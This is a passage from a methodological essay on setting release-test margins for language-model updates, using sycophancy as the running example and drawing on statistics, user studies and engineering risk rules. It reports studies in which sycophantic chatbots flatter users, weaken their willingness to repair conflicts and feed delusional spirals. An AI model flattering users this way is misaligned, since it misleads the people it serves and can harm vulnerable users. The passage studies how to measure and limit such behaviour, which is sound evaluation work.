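Setting a margin from run-to-run noise would also require many runs. If the standard deviation of 0.4 points came from only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 0.2 to 2.5 points, and the margin could be anywhere from 0.6 to 7 points. With 20 runs, the margin could still range from about 0.9 to 1.7 points. Few developers can afford to train a large model 20 times to set a margin, although repeating only the last stage of training is cheaper.

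A more basic problem is that the margin is wider when training is more erratic. The three deflection rates for ufakzeka-1 have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, which gives a margin of 7.8 points. The average rate is 7.4%, so an update could double it and still be within the margin. A developer that made its training more consistent would face a stricter limit, just as the placebo method penalizes a developer whose early training already produces little sycophancy.

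Setting the margin this way also confuses variation between training runs with uncertainty about the model that ships. A developer ships one *checkpoint*, a saved set of model weights, and that checkpoint has a definite sycophancy rate on a given population of prompts. Testing more prompts narrows the uncertainty about that rate to almost nothing. The 0.4 points describe how the rate would have varied among other checkpoints that the developer could have trained but did not ship. If the unlucky seed produced a model with a rate of 6.1%, its users will experience that rate even if another seed would have given 5%.

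A change of seed can thus cause a real regression. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned pairs of small language models to classify text and tested whether a statistical audit could tell good updates from bad. In some pairs, the update was only a new seed or refreshed data, but the new model was less accurate. Balachandran counts the audit's alarms on these pairs as correct.

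Retraining noise matters for deciding what caused a regression, though it doesn't make the regression more acceptable to users. If the candidate's true rate is 0.6 points above the incumbent's, that gap is about one standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same recipe, so the developer would have little reason to blame the new training data. The developer could train the candidate again with another seed, choose the less sycophantic version and confirm the choice on fresh prompts.

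### A margin of three standard errors

A cheaper approach needs no retraining. The developer calculates the standard error of the difference between the two models' measured rates and sets the margin at some multiple $k$ of it:

$$m = k\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin now depends on $n$, the number of prompts per model, so it may not be cautious even though three standard errors is a demanding threshold in many other settings. The next table uses $k = 3$ and an incumbent rate of 5%.

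| Prompts per model | Margin | Chance that an equally good candidate passes | Chance that a candidate 2 points worse passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.6 points | 85% | about 35% |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 85% | about 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 0.46 points | 85% | practically zero |

Under the three-standard-error rule, a developer can greatly improve a bad candidate's chance of passing by running fewer prompts, while running more doesn't help a good candidate. With a fixed margin of 2 points, a candidate 2 points worse would have a 2.5% chance of passing at any sample size, and more prompts would help a good candidate. The candidate in the running example would fail the three-standard-error rule with 4,000 or 40,000 prompts per model but pass with 400, if the measured rates stayed about the same.

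The algebra shows why. A candidate passes a non-inferiority test if the observed difference $\hat d$ plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin. When the margin is itself $k$ standard errors, this becomes

$$\hat d + 1.96\,SE < k\,SE \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat d < (k - 1.96)\,SE$$

With $k = 3.92$, the candidate passes whenever the observed increase is below 1.96 standard errors, meaning it is not statistically significant. This is the same rule as the "no detected harm" gate, which often released harmful candidates in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. A smaller $k$ makes the gate stricter, but it still tolerates larger regressions when the test is smaller.

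The rule also counts sampling noise twice, because it widens the margin to allow for chance variation in the prompts and answers, which the confidence interval already covers. A margin based on retraining noise has the same problem if the developer doesn't first subtract the sampling noise from the spread between runs. With 400 prompts per run, the raw spread in the earlier example would be about 1.2 points instead of 0.4, and the margin would be 3.3 points instead of 1.1.

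### The smallest margin a test can resolve

Noise has a proper use in planning the test. The sample-size formula from the first section, solved for the margin, gives the smallest regression that a test of a given size can be expected to rule out:

$$m_{\min} = (1.96 + 1.28)\,SE \approx 3.24\,SE$$

A candidate as good as the incumbent has a 90% chance of passing at this margin. The formula has the same form as the rule just rejected, with $k = 3.24$, but the developer uses it to check whether the test is precise enough, not to set the margin. The developer first sets the margin by deciding from outside evidence how large a regression it can tolerate, then compares that margin with $m_{\min}$. If the margin is smaller than $m_{\min}$, the developer needs a more precise test; otherwise the test is adequate and the margin stays the same.

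| Prompts per model | Smallest margin with separate prompts | Smallest margin with the same prompts, 4% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 40,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

The last column shows what the developer gains by giving both models the same prompts. A prompt is *discordant* if exactly one of the two models gives a sycophantic answer. Prompts on which both models flatter, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference between their rates, so the noise depends only on the discordant share $d$. For two equally good models, the number of prompts needed is

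$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

With $d$ = 4% and a margin of 1 point, this gives $10.5 \times 0.04 / 0.0001$, or about 4,200 prompts, compared with 10,000 per model for separate sets. In the paired version of the running example, only the incumbent flattered on 50 prompts and only the candidate on 74. This discordant share of 3.1% would require about 3,300 prompts. If the two models' answers were statistically independent, the share would be 9.5% and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed per model.

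Prediction noise limits how much pairing can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the earlier model that flatters half the time on a tenth of the prompts answers every prompt twice, its two answers will differ on 5% of prompts. Even a perfect copy of the incumbent would therefore need about 5,200 prompts to pass reliably. Averaging five answers per prompt from each model would reduce the requirement to about 1,050 prompts. The total number of answers is about the same, so this helps when good prompts are scarcer than computing time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* suggests that paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller.

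Real updates can change many individual answers while the average barely moves. Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions. When they compared one randomly chosen answer per question, between 9% and 24% of questions were discordant, depending on the benchmark and the pair of models. Pairing would still have cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about five on a knowledge test and two on IFBench. The models answered only about half to two thirds of the questions correctly, and at those rates answers can flip on far more questions than they can for a behavior that occurs 5% of the time.

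Some flips occur even without random sampling. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) turned sampling off and compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The older versions solved 121 to 296 of the programming problems in MBPP, and the newer ones failed on 17 to 40 of these. A developer should therefore measure the discordant share in a pilot test before relying on 4%.

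### Checking only the disagreements

When people have to check the answers, their labor may limit a test more than computing time does. Balachandran's DISCERN protocol saves labor by having people check answers only where the incumbent and candidate models disagree. If both models give the same answer to a short factual question, for instance, they are either both right or both wrong, so checking the answer wouldn't help show which model is better.

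The protocol has two stages. In the first, the developer runs both models on the same unlabeled inputs and tracks how often they disagree. If they disagree on at most 0.6% of inputs, their error rates can't differ by more than 0.6 percentage points, so the candidate meets a 1-point tolerance without anyone checking an answer. The developer can stop at this stage once the upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate is below the tolerance.

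Otherwise, people check a random sample of the disagreements. Each checked case is weighted to represent unchecked ones too, so if people check a quarter of the disagreements, each counts four times. The candidate passes once the upper confidence limit for the regression falls below the tolerance, and triggers an alarm if the lower limit rises above zero. The intervals are wide enough that the developer can look at the results after every new label and stop at any time without raising the error rate. Balachandran also shows how to split one error budget across successive updates.

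In his experiments with a 1-point tolerance, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates needed no labels. Another 163 audits needed labels because the models disagreed too often, and the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labeled every input. Within 5,000 inputs, the protocol detected 651 of the 660 updates that he had deliberately damaged by at least 2 points. It never raised an alarm about a harmless update in the main experiments.

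The 56% figure reflects the kinds of updates he tested. Most were small changes to simple classifiers, such as storing the weights with less precision, and the old and new versions typically disagreed on 0.3% of inputs or fewer. Among his 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models, the disagreement rate reached 31%. Those models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and only classified short texts by sentiment or topic.

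DISCERN doesn't cover sycophancy in free-form answers. Balachandran assumes that identical outputs always receive the same score and explicitly excludes open-ended text scored by a judge. Two chatbots almost never write the same paragraph, so nearly every prompt would count as a disagreement and the savings would disappear. A developer might try to have an automated grader label each answer as sycophantic or not, then have people review only the prompts on which the labels differ. But when the grader gives both answers the same label, it may be wrong about one of them, so the developer would have to check some of those prompts too. DISCERN is a better fit for multiple-choice questions and short factual answers, including some tests of hallucination.

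### Tolerances in three studies

Some researchers have used noise, or something close to it, to choose a tolerance. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) designed a test that raises an alarm when a model's behavior has changed by more than a set amount (*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*). They score each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity, then compare the scores of the model's original and current versions using a *neural net distance*. This is roughly the largest gap between the two versions' averages that a small neural network can produce by transforming the scores.

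To audit toxicity in Llama 3, one study used a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance between the model and itself with different sampling settings. All five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks exceeded that tolerance and triggered the alarm every time. For translation quality, the study used 0.0072, the distance between the model's scores with simple prompts and with prompts that included examples.

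These tolerances have a better basis than a multiple of the standard error. An operator might already switch sampling settings without a safety review, so the switch is a rough guide to what the operator considers minor. It is reliable only if someone has checked that the switch is harmless. Richter and colleagues also compared each of three models with itself under the same settings but different random seeds. False alarms stayed below 5% even with zero tolerance, so random sampling alone did not require a tolerance.

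Their test can't replace a non-inferiority test, because it has the same weakness as the "no detected harm" gate: a shorter audit is less likely to raise an alarm. The distance also doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions. In the translation experiment, the test raised an alarm for a model that translated much better than Llama 3.

Xu and Wu set a tolerance for individual questions. They asked each of their 900 questions 50 times per model and counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. To measure noise, they pooled the 100 results for each question, randomly reassigned them to the two models and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as changed. This is a sound use of noise because it shows how often the procedure would report changes if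 the models were identical.

The shuffling doesn't justify the 20-point threshold, though, and Xu and Wu don't tie that figure to any consequence for users. They did try other thresholds. On IFBench, 13.3% of questions were reliably worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and lowering the threshold to 10 points raised this only to 14.0%. The change is small partly because, with 50 answers per model, even a 10-point rise from 0 failures to 5 is not statistically significant. A margin on the average score can also miss regressions on individual questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, while 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse.

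A tolerance that is too tight for the noise can block a correct update. Akhtyamov simulated an automated system that screens customers for a lender and has to adapt when the rules change. A gate accepted an update only if it significantly reduced errors and turned no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions into mistakes. In the hardest scenario, the gate blocked the correct update in 5 of 10 runs, but in none when the tolerance was raised to 1%.

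The simulation reversed 2% of decisions at random, and some outdated decisions were right only because of such a reversal. When the correct update fixed the underlying rule, the same reversal made the decision wrong. The gate counted these cases as damage and did not offset them against the much larger number of mistakes the update fixed. Akhtyamov concludes that a fixed tolerance "conflates noise with regression" and proposes scaling it to the noise expected in the cases an update changes.

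The proposal makes sense for a gate that counts only changes for the worse. If the sycophancy model from the earlier example were run twice on the same prompts, about 2.6% of its clean answers would be sycophantic in the second run. A gate that allowed only 1% would fail the model even when comparing it with itself. Unlike a standard error, this expected 2.6% doesn't shrink with more prompts, so allowing for it doesn't make a small test easier to pass. A simpler fix is to count changes in both directions, as the paired non-inferiority test does, so that random flips cancel on average.

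Akhtyamov's simulation favors a 1% tolerance over 0.5% because the correct update could pass at 1%. It doesn't show that 1% is an acceptable amount of damage. The gate admitted no harmful update at either tolerance, so Akhtyamov could measure the effect of being too strict but not of being too lenient. The simulated system also followed fixed rules with random errors and contained no language model.

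The European Medicines Agency's warning against "an arbitrary achievable margin" applies to this kind of reasoning. The agency also distinguishes the margin from the effect sizes that statisticians use to plan a trial's power.

Suppose the developer in the running example has good reason to tolerate no more than half a point of extra sycophancy. With 4,000 shared prompts and a discordant share of 4%, its test can resolve only about 1 point. Resolving half a point would take about 16,800 prompts. If the developer can't run that many, it should keep the half-point margin and report that the test is too small to show whether the candidate meets it.

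## Margins from harm to users

A better reason for a half-point margin would be the number of people that extra sycophantic answers would harm. The developer decides how many extra harms per week it will accept, then works backward to the regression that would cause that many:

$$m = \frac{H}{N \times s \times h}$$

Here $H$ is the number of extra harms accepted per week, $N$ is the number of weekly users, and $s$ is the share of them who have a relevant conversation that week. The last input, $h$, is the chance that a sycophantic answer causes a harm that a non-sycophantic answer would not have caused.

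Suppose the model in the running example has 100 million weekly users, and 10% of them ask once a week for an opinion on something like a business plan or a family quarrel. If one sycophantic answer in 1,000 causes harm and the developer accepts 50 extra harms per week, the margin is

$$m = \frac{50}{100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.001} = 0.005 = 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The candidate fails, because its interval reaches 1.6 points. The same inputs also express the test result in people. The incumbent's 5% rate already causes about 500 harms per week, and the candidate's observed rise of 0.6 points would add 60. The interval runs from about 40 fewer harms to about 160 more. (All of this assumes that the test rate matches the rate in real conversations of this kind.)

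The result depends heavily on the harm chance, which is a guess:

| Chance that a sycophantic answer causes harm | Margin | Candidate in the running example | Prompts per model for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 points | passes | about 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 points | fails | about 40,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 points | fails | about 4 million |

Better estimates of the other inputs barely make the margin more accurate while the chance of harm is this uncertain. If the exposed share could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the chance of harm by a factor of 10, and the errors are independent, the margin could be wrong by a factor of about 11. Knowing the exposed share exactly would only reduce that to 10.

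The developer could avoid the unknown inputs by limiting the *relative* increase in harm. If it accepts 10% more harms than the incumbent causes, then $H = 0.1 \times p_I N s h$, and the formula reduces to $m = 0.1\,p_I$, again 0.5 points. This is equivalent to setting a relative margin of 1.1. Without the other inputs, the developer can't justify accepting 10%, because it doesn't know whether that means five people or 5,000.

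### How many users are exposed

The number of users is the easiest input to obtain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million by February 2026. With that many users and the other inputs unchanged, the margin would be 0.056 points.

The exposed share depends on which conversations count as relevant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures for severe harms. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with 800 million users, the first group is about 560,000 people and each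 of the others about 1.2 million. If one in 100 bad answers to the first group harmed someone, a limit of 50 extra harms would give a margin of about 0.9 percentage points for conversations with that group.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low figures, because a detector sensitive enough to be useful also flags some people wrongly. Suppose the true share is 0.03%, and the detector catches 80% of those users but flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, more than twice the true share, and a margin based on that figure would be less than half as wide as it should be. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

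The formula also assumes one relevant answer per exposed user, but someone in a crisis may send a chatbot hundreds of messages. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages. A developer has to use the same unit throughout, so if $h$ is the chance of harm per answer, $N \times s$ has to be the number of relevant answers.

Exposure also differs between products. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which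 made up about 40% of use. An exposed share measured on a general chatbot would therefore be too high for a coding assistant.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

Experiments can measure what happens when an answer is sycophantic instead of neutral or critical, which is the comparison that $h$ requires. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, then read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot.

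The sycophantic replies made people feel more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chats. The live result is the most relevant to a release decision, because participants discussed their own conflicts and the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. But the experiment measured people's intentions just after the chat, not their later behavior. The researchers also chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, according to the 2025 preprint of the same work.

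In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. But the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. A 0.19-point loss of satisfaction is a small harm, but it could affect a very large number of users.

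Conlon and Schwardmann found a more favorable result. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet compared with having no chatbot, talking to it pulled participants away from their first leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted it would push people further toward their leanings.

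This shows that a sycophantic assistant can still be useful, but a release test compares two assistants. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap in arguments rose from 29 to 59 points, and the chatbot pulled users away from their first leanings less strongly. A regression in sycophancy can therefore reduce an assistant's benefit to users even if they remain better off than with no assistant.

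### From a change in attitude to a chance of harm

The experiments report average shifts on a scale, while the formula needs a probability. A rough conversion is possible if attitudes follow a bell curve and sycophancy shifts everyone by the same amount:

$$h = \Phi(z+d) - \Phi(z)$$

where $d$ is the shift in standard deviations, $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and $z$ is the point below which someone counts as harmed. For willingness to repair a conflict in the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, the reported interval and sample size imply a $d$ of about 0.26.

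| Share harmed without sycophancy | Share harmed with sycophancy | Chance of harm, $h$ | Margin with a limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.9% | about 1 in 13 | 0.006 points |
| 1% | 1.9% | about 1 in 110 | 0.05 points |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | about 1 in 770 | 0.4 points |

The same experimental result gives margins that differ by a factor of more than 60, depending on where harm is assumed to begin. The first row might represent an apology that someone never makes and the last row might represent the end of a friendship, so a developer would not want the same limit of 50 for both. The conversion also treats a whole eight-turn chat as one answer and assumes that people do what they say they intend to do.

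There is some evidence that people act on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long randomized trial of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Giving patients access to a chatbot changed clinical decisions in the direction of its advice, even though a doctor saw each patient.

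The least understood step is whether users who believe or act on a bad answer suffer lasting harm. Much of the evidence on severe harm consists of case counts. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 documented cases in which long chatbot conversations left people convinced of outlandish ideas. No one knows how many people had similar conversations without being harmed, so the count can't be converted into a probability of harm.

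In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of whom were having their first psychotic episode. But the search could only find cases that clinicians had recorded, and the 0.013% is a share of patients in care, not of people who received sycophantic answers. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, reaches the same conclusion about the existing evidence on psychosis.

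A developer's own logs come closer to the right denominator. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they regretted an action in 0.018%. If 0.5% of all conversations contained a sycophantic answer, and those answers caused all of the false beliefs, $h$ would be about 1 in 10 for this fairly mild kind of harm. The true figure could be lower, because some of those users would have held the belief anyway, or higher, because most people don't return to a chatbot to report the damage. User ratings can't replace this kind of analysis, because conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

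Measuring $h$ properly would take a randomized trial, which would be either too large to run or hard to justify. Suppose the harm happens to one exposed user in 10,000 each week for other reasons. If $h$ is 1 in 1,000, the candidate's extra 0.6 points of sycophancy would add only six cases per million exposed users. An A/B test would need about 58 million exposed users per group to detect that reliably, but the product has only 10 million. Comparing an always-sycophantic chatbot with one that never flatters would take only about 12,600 people per group, but the sycophantic chatbot would harm about a dozen people on average.

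The formula also treats each answer as a separate risk. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift toward delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes when no single answer looks unsafe. If the tenth sycophantic answer is more dangerous than the first, $h$ increases with the behavior rate, and a margin based on the average answer is too wide.

### Harm from hallucinated answers

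The same formula works for hallucination, with $h$ as the chance that a false statement causes harm. Experts can help estimate $h$ by judging how dangerous an answer would be if someone followed it. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. They rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still useful for separating harmless errors from dangerous ones. It doesn't show how many patients would have followed the unsafe advice.

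User studies show that the decisions people make with a model depend on more than its answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some participants used a language model, and others used their own sources. Although such models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, Bean and colleagues concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in 30 conversations the team inspected by hand, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

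The extra harm from an update depends partly on how the new model handles incomplete questions. A hallucination test with complete, well-written questions would miss this, so a small change in the hallucination rate may not reflect the extra harm. Most other experiments measure outcomes that come before harm. The studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gave people wrong answers about topics such as medicine and nutrition, then recorded whether people relied on those answers or answered correctly themselves, but not whether anyone came to harm later.

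### Total harm and risk per user

Even with a reliable $h$, the developer has to choose between limiting total harm and limiting each user's risk. The limit of 50 harms per week is a total. A limit on the extra weekly risk $r$ to each exposed user gives a simpler formula, in which the number of users no longer appears:

$$m = \frac{r}{h}$$

If $r$ is 1 in 200,000 and $h$ is 1 in 1,000, the margin is 0.5 percentage points for a product of any size. The two limits give the same margin at 100 million users and diverge as the product grows or shrinks.

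| Weekly users | Margin from a total limit of 50 | Prompts per model for 90% power | Extra weekly harms allowed by the per-user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 points | about 400 | 5 |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | about 40,000 | 50 |
| 500 million | 0.1 points | about 1 million | 250 |
| 900 million | 0.056 points | about 3.2 million | 450 |

A total limit becomes stricter as a product grows, which is partly justified because a company that serves more people can do more damage with one mistake and can usually afford more testing. But the limit is very loose for small products. With 10 million users, it would let the sycophancy rate double from 5% to 10%, so each user could face ten times as much extra risk as a user of the larger product. The total harm allowed also depends on how the market is divided. Ten companies with 10 million users each could together add 500 harms per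 week, while one company serving the same 100 million people could add 50.

A per-user limit gives users of large and small products the same protection, but it allows total harm to grow with the number of users. With 900 million users, the developer could add 450 harms per week without exceeding the limit.

Industrial safety engineers use the same distinction. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* explains that when two operators work in the same spot instead of one, the risk to each individual is the same but the group risk is higher. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes a British government document as saying that regulators have to address both individual risk and society's concerns about a hazard. A developer can address both by calculating the two margins and using the smaller one. In the example, the per-user limit would apply below 100 million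 users and the total limit above that.

### Severity, vulnerable groups and harms prevented

So far, the formula has counted every harm equally. One alternative is to give each type of harm a weight. Suppose one sycophantic answer in 1,000 leads to a decision the user regrets, with a weight of 1, and one in 100,000 contributes to a psychiatric emergency, with a weight of 1,000. The weighted harm per answer is

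$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.00001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.011$$

and a limit of 50 weighted harms gives a margin of about 0.045 points. The emergencies account for more than 90% of the weighted harm, so the margin depends mainly on the weight of 1,000 and the chance of 1 in 100,000, the two numbers with the least evidence behind them.

If a developer sets a separate limit for each harm, it doesn't have to decide how many regretted decisions equal one emergency. Suppose it accepts 50 extra regretted decisions and one extra emergency per week. If the first limit gives a margin of 0.5 points and the second gives 1 point, the developer uses the stricter margin, 0.5 points. It still has to decide how many emergencies to accept, but it has to state that number openly.

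Severe harm probably falls mostly on a few people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations, and harmful patterns were more common when users were more vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that milder effects are concentrated in this way, since sycophancy remained the main influence after they accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

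An average can hide a regression that affects only vulnerable users. Suppose 1% of the 10 million exposed users are vulnerable, sycophantic answers harm one in ten of them, and nobody else comes to harm. The average chance of harm is still 1 in 1,000, so the margin is still 0.5 points. Now suppose an update raises sycophancy by 5 points, but only in conversations with vulnerable users. The overall rate increases by just 0.05 points, a tenth of the margin, yet the update causes

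$$100{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 500$$

extra harms per week, ten times the limit. The developer therefore needs a separate test on prompts that resemble these users' conversations. The formula gives a margin of 0.5 points for that test as well, so it needs about 40,000 such prompts per model if the incumbent's rate there is also 5%.

An update may also prevent harm. OpenAI's October 2025 update, which improved responses in sensitive conversations, would have been worth releasing even if it had made the model slightly more flattering elsewhere. Suppose the candidate in the running example also cuts unsafe answers from 20% to 8% in conversations about suicide, which 0.15% of its 100 million users have each week. If one unsafe answer in 100 causes harm, this would prevent

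$$150{,}000 \times 0.12 \times 0.01 = 180$$

harms per week, against about 60 extra harms from sycophancy, or about 160 at the upper end of the interval. Releasing the candidate would then reduce total harm. But if only one unsafe answer in 1,000 causes harm, the update prevents just 18 harms, and the balance is reversed. The developer would be subtracting one guess from another.

The people who benefit are also different from the people who are harmed. It seems better to keep the margin fixed and treat any exception as a separate decision, as European drug regulators do when they weigh a new drug's proven advantages against its risks. Before making an exception, the developer should check whether it could keep the improvement without the extra sycophancy. It should count only improvements it has tested as strictly as the regression.

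### What engineering safety rules offer

A British rule requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Its central idea is to check for avoidable risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traces the rule to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the risk has to be "weighed against the measures necessary to eliminate" it. HSE says the courts have given little other guidance on what ALARP means.

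HSE's framework divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, risks in the top region are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and risks in the bottom region need no further reduction. In the middle region, an operator should reduce the risk unless the cost is disproportionate to the benefit.

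Applying ALARP to a language model requires estimating the cost of removing the regression. If the candidate adds 60 harms per week and the next update is 12 weeks away, releasing it unchanged would cause about 720 additional harms. If another round of training would remove the regression for $1 million, the cost is about $1,400 per harm avoided. The developer would still need to decide how much avoiding a harm is worth, and the estimate of 60 depends on the same uncertain $h$. But ALARP can require a developer to fix a regression even when it is within the margin, if the fix is cheap.

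The boundaries between the regions look more like margins. According to Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* clearly defines them for individual risk but only offers guidance on risks to groups. Even the individual boundaries would not give a developer its margin, because they apply to the whole risk that a hazard poses to a person, whereas a margin covers the increase from one update. The developer would also need to know how much risk the incumbent already poses and how much of the remainder one update may use. Companies that draw up their own risk charts face a more basic difficulty. In *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a paper on railway risk, van Veen points out that the people who use a chart of acceptable and unacceptable risks choose its limits themselves.

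The French principle GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*) requires a new railway or similar system to be at least as safe overall as an existing one, which avoids the need to set an acceptable level of risk. A decree of May 2003 made this compulsory for urban guided transport, such as metros and trams, according to a guide from STRMTG, the French government's technical service for these systems. A later STRMTG guide, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), applies the principle to automated road transport.

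The comparison fits language models well because the incumbent is an obvious reference, and the developer doesn't have to decide how many harms are acceptable. If "overall" covers all types of harm together, a candidate could cause 60 more harms through sycophancy and still comply if it prevented at least 60 others. But the rule tolerates no overall increase, and a test with a zero margin would almost always reject an equally safe candidate, so a developer following the rule would still have to choose a small positive margin for the test.

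European railway rules let operators show that a risk is acceptable by following established standards or by comparison with a similar system, and if neither works, operators estimate the risk explicitly, according to Global Railway Review. The rules also set maximum failure rates for purely technical failures that could have critical or catastrophic consequences. Those limits apply to hazards whose consequences engineers can trace, such as a failed brake. A developer setting a similar limit for sycophantic answers would first have to establish how often they lead to harm.

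## Margins from stakeholder judgment

If nobody knows how often sycophantic answers lead to harm, a developer can ask people how large a regression they would accept. Drug regulators recommend something similar when clinical evidence is sparse. The resulting margin depends on whom the developer asks, how it words the question and how it combines the answers.

### What to ask

The European Medicines Agency tells sponsors to keep the margin separate from two quantities that people easily confuse with it, the *minimal clinically important difference* (roughly the smallest change that patients notice and care about) and the *target difference* (the improvement that a superiority trial is designed to detect). It expects an irrelevant loss to be smaller than either. A loss as large as the smallest important difference is already important. However, Tweed, Quartagno and colleagues (2024) say in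 *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials* that trials usually define the margin as the smallest clinically important difference.

Users' ability to notice a change is a poor guide to a sycophancy margin. If the rate rises from 5% to 6%, someone who asks for an opinion once a week gets one extra sycophantic answer in about two years. No individual could detect that, but 10 million such users would get 100,000 extra sycophantic answers a week. A target difference is also a poor guide, because if the last update was designed to cut sycophancy from 7% to 5%, a margin of 2 points would let the next update undo the whole improvement.

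People find small percentages hard to judge, so asking about counts helps. Schumi and Wittes suggest that clinicians picture 100 patients and decide how many extra failures they could accept. For sycophancy, a question about 1,000 answers would work better: "The current model flatters users in 50 of every 1,000 answers to these prompts. How many more would you accept from an update?"

The question should also say whether the update has any advantages. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests that investigators ask what difference would be enough to reject the new treatment, or how large a loss would be acceptable given its advantages. People may give a larger number when the question mentions advantages.

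### Delphi rounds

In a *Delphi* process, panelists answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. To get a sycophancy margin this way, a developer would take these steps:

1. Recruit the panel and send everyone the same briefing, with examples of sycophantic answers and the evidence on harm.
2. Ask each panelist privately for a limit and the reasons for it.
3. Send back the median, the spread and the reasons, without names.
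4. Ask again, and stop according to a rule written before the first round.

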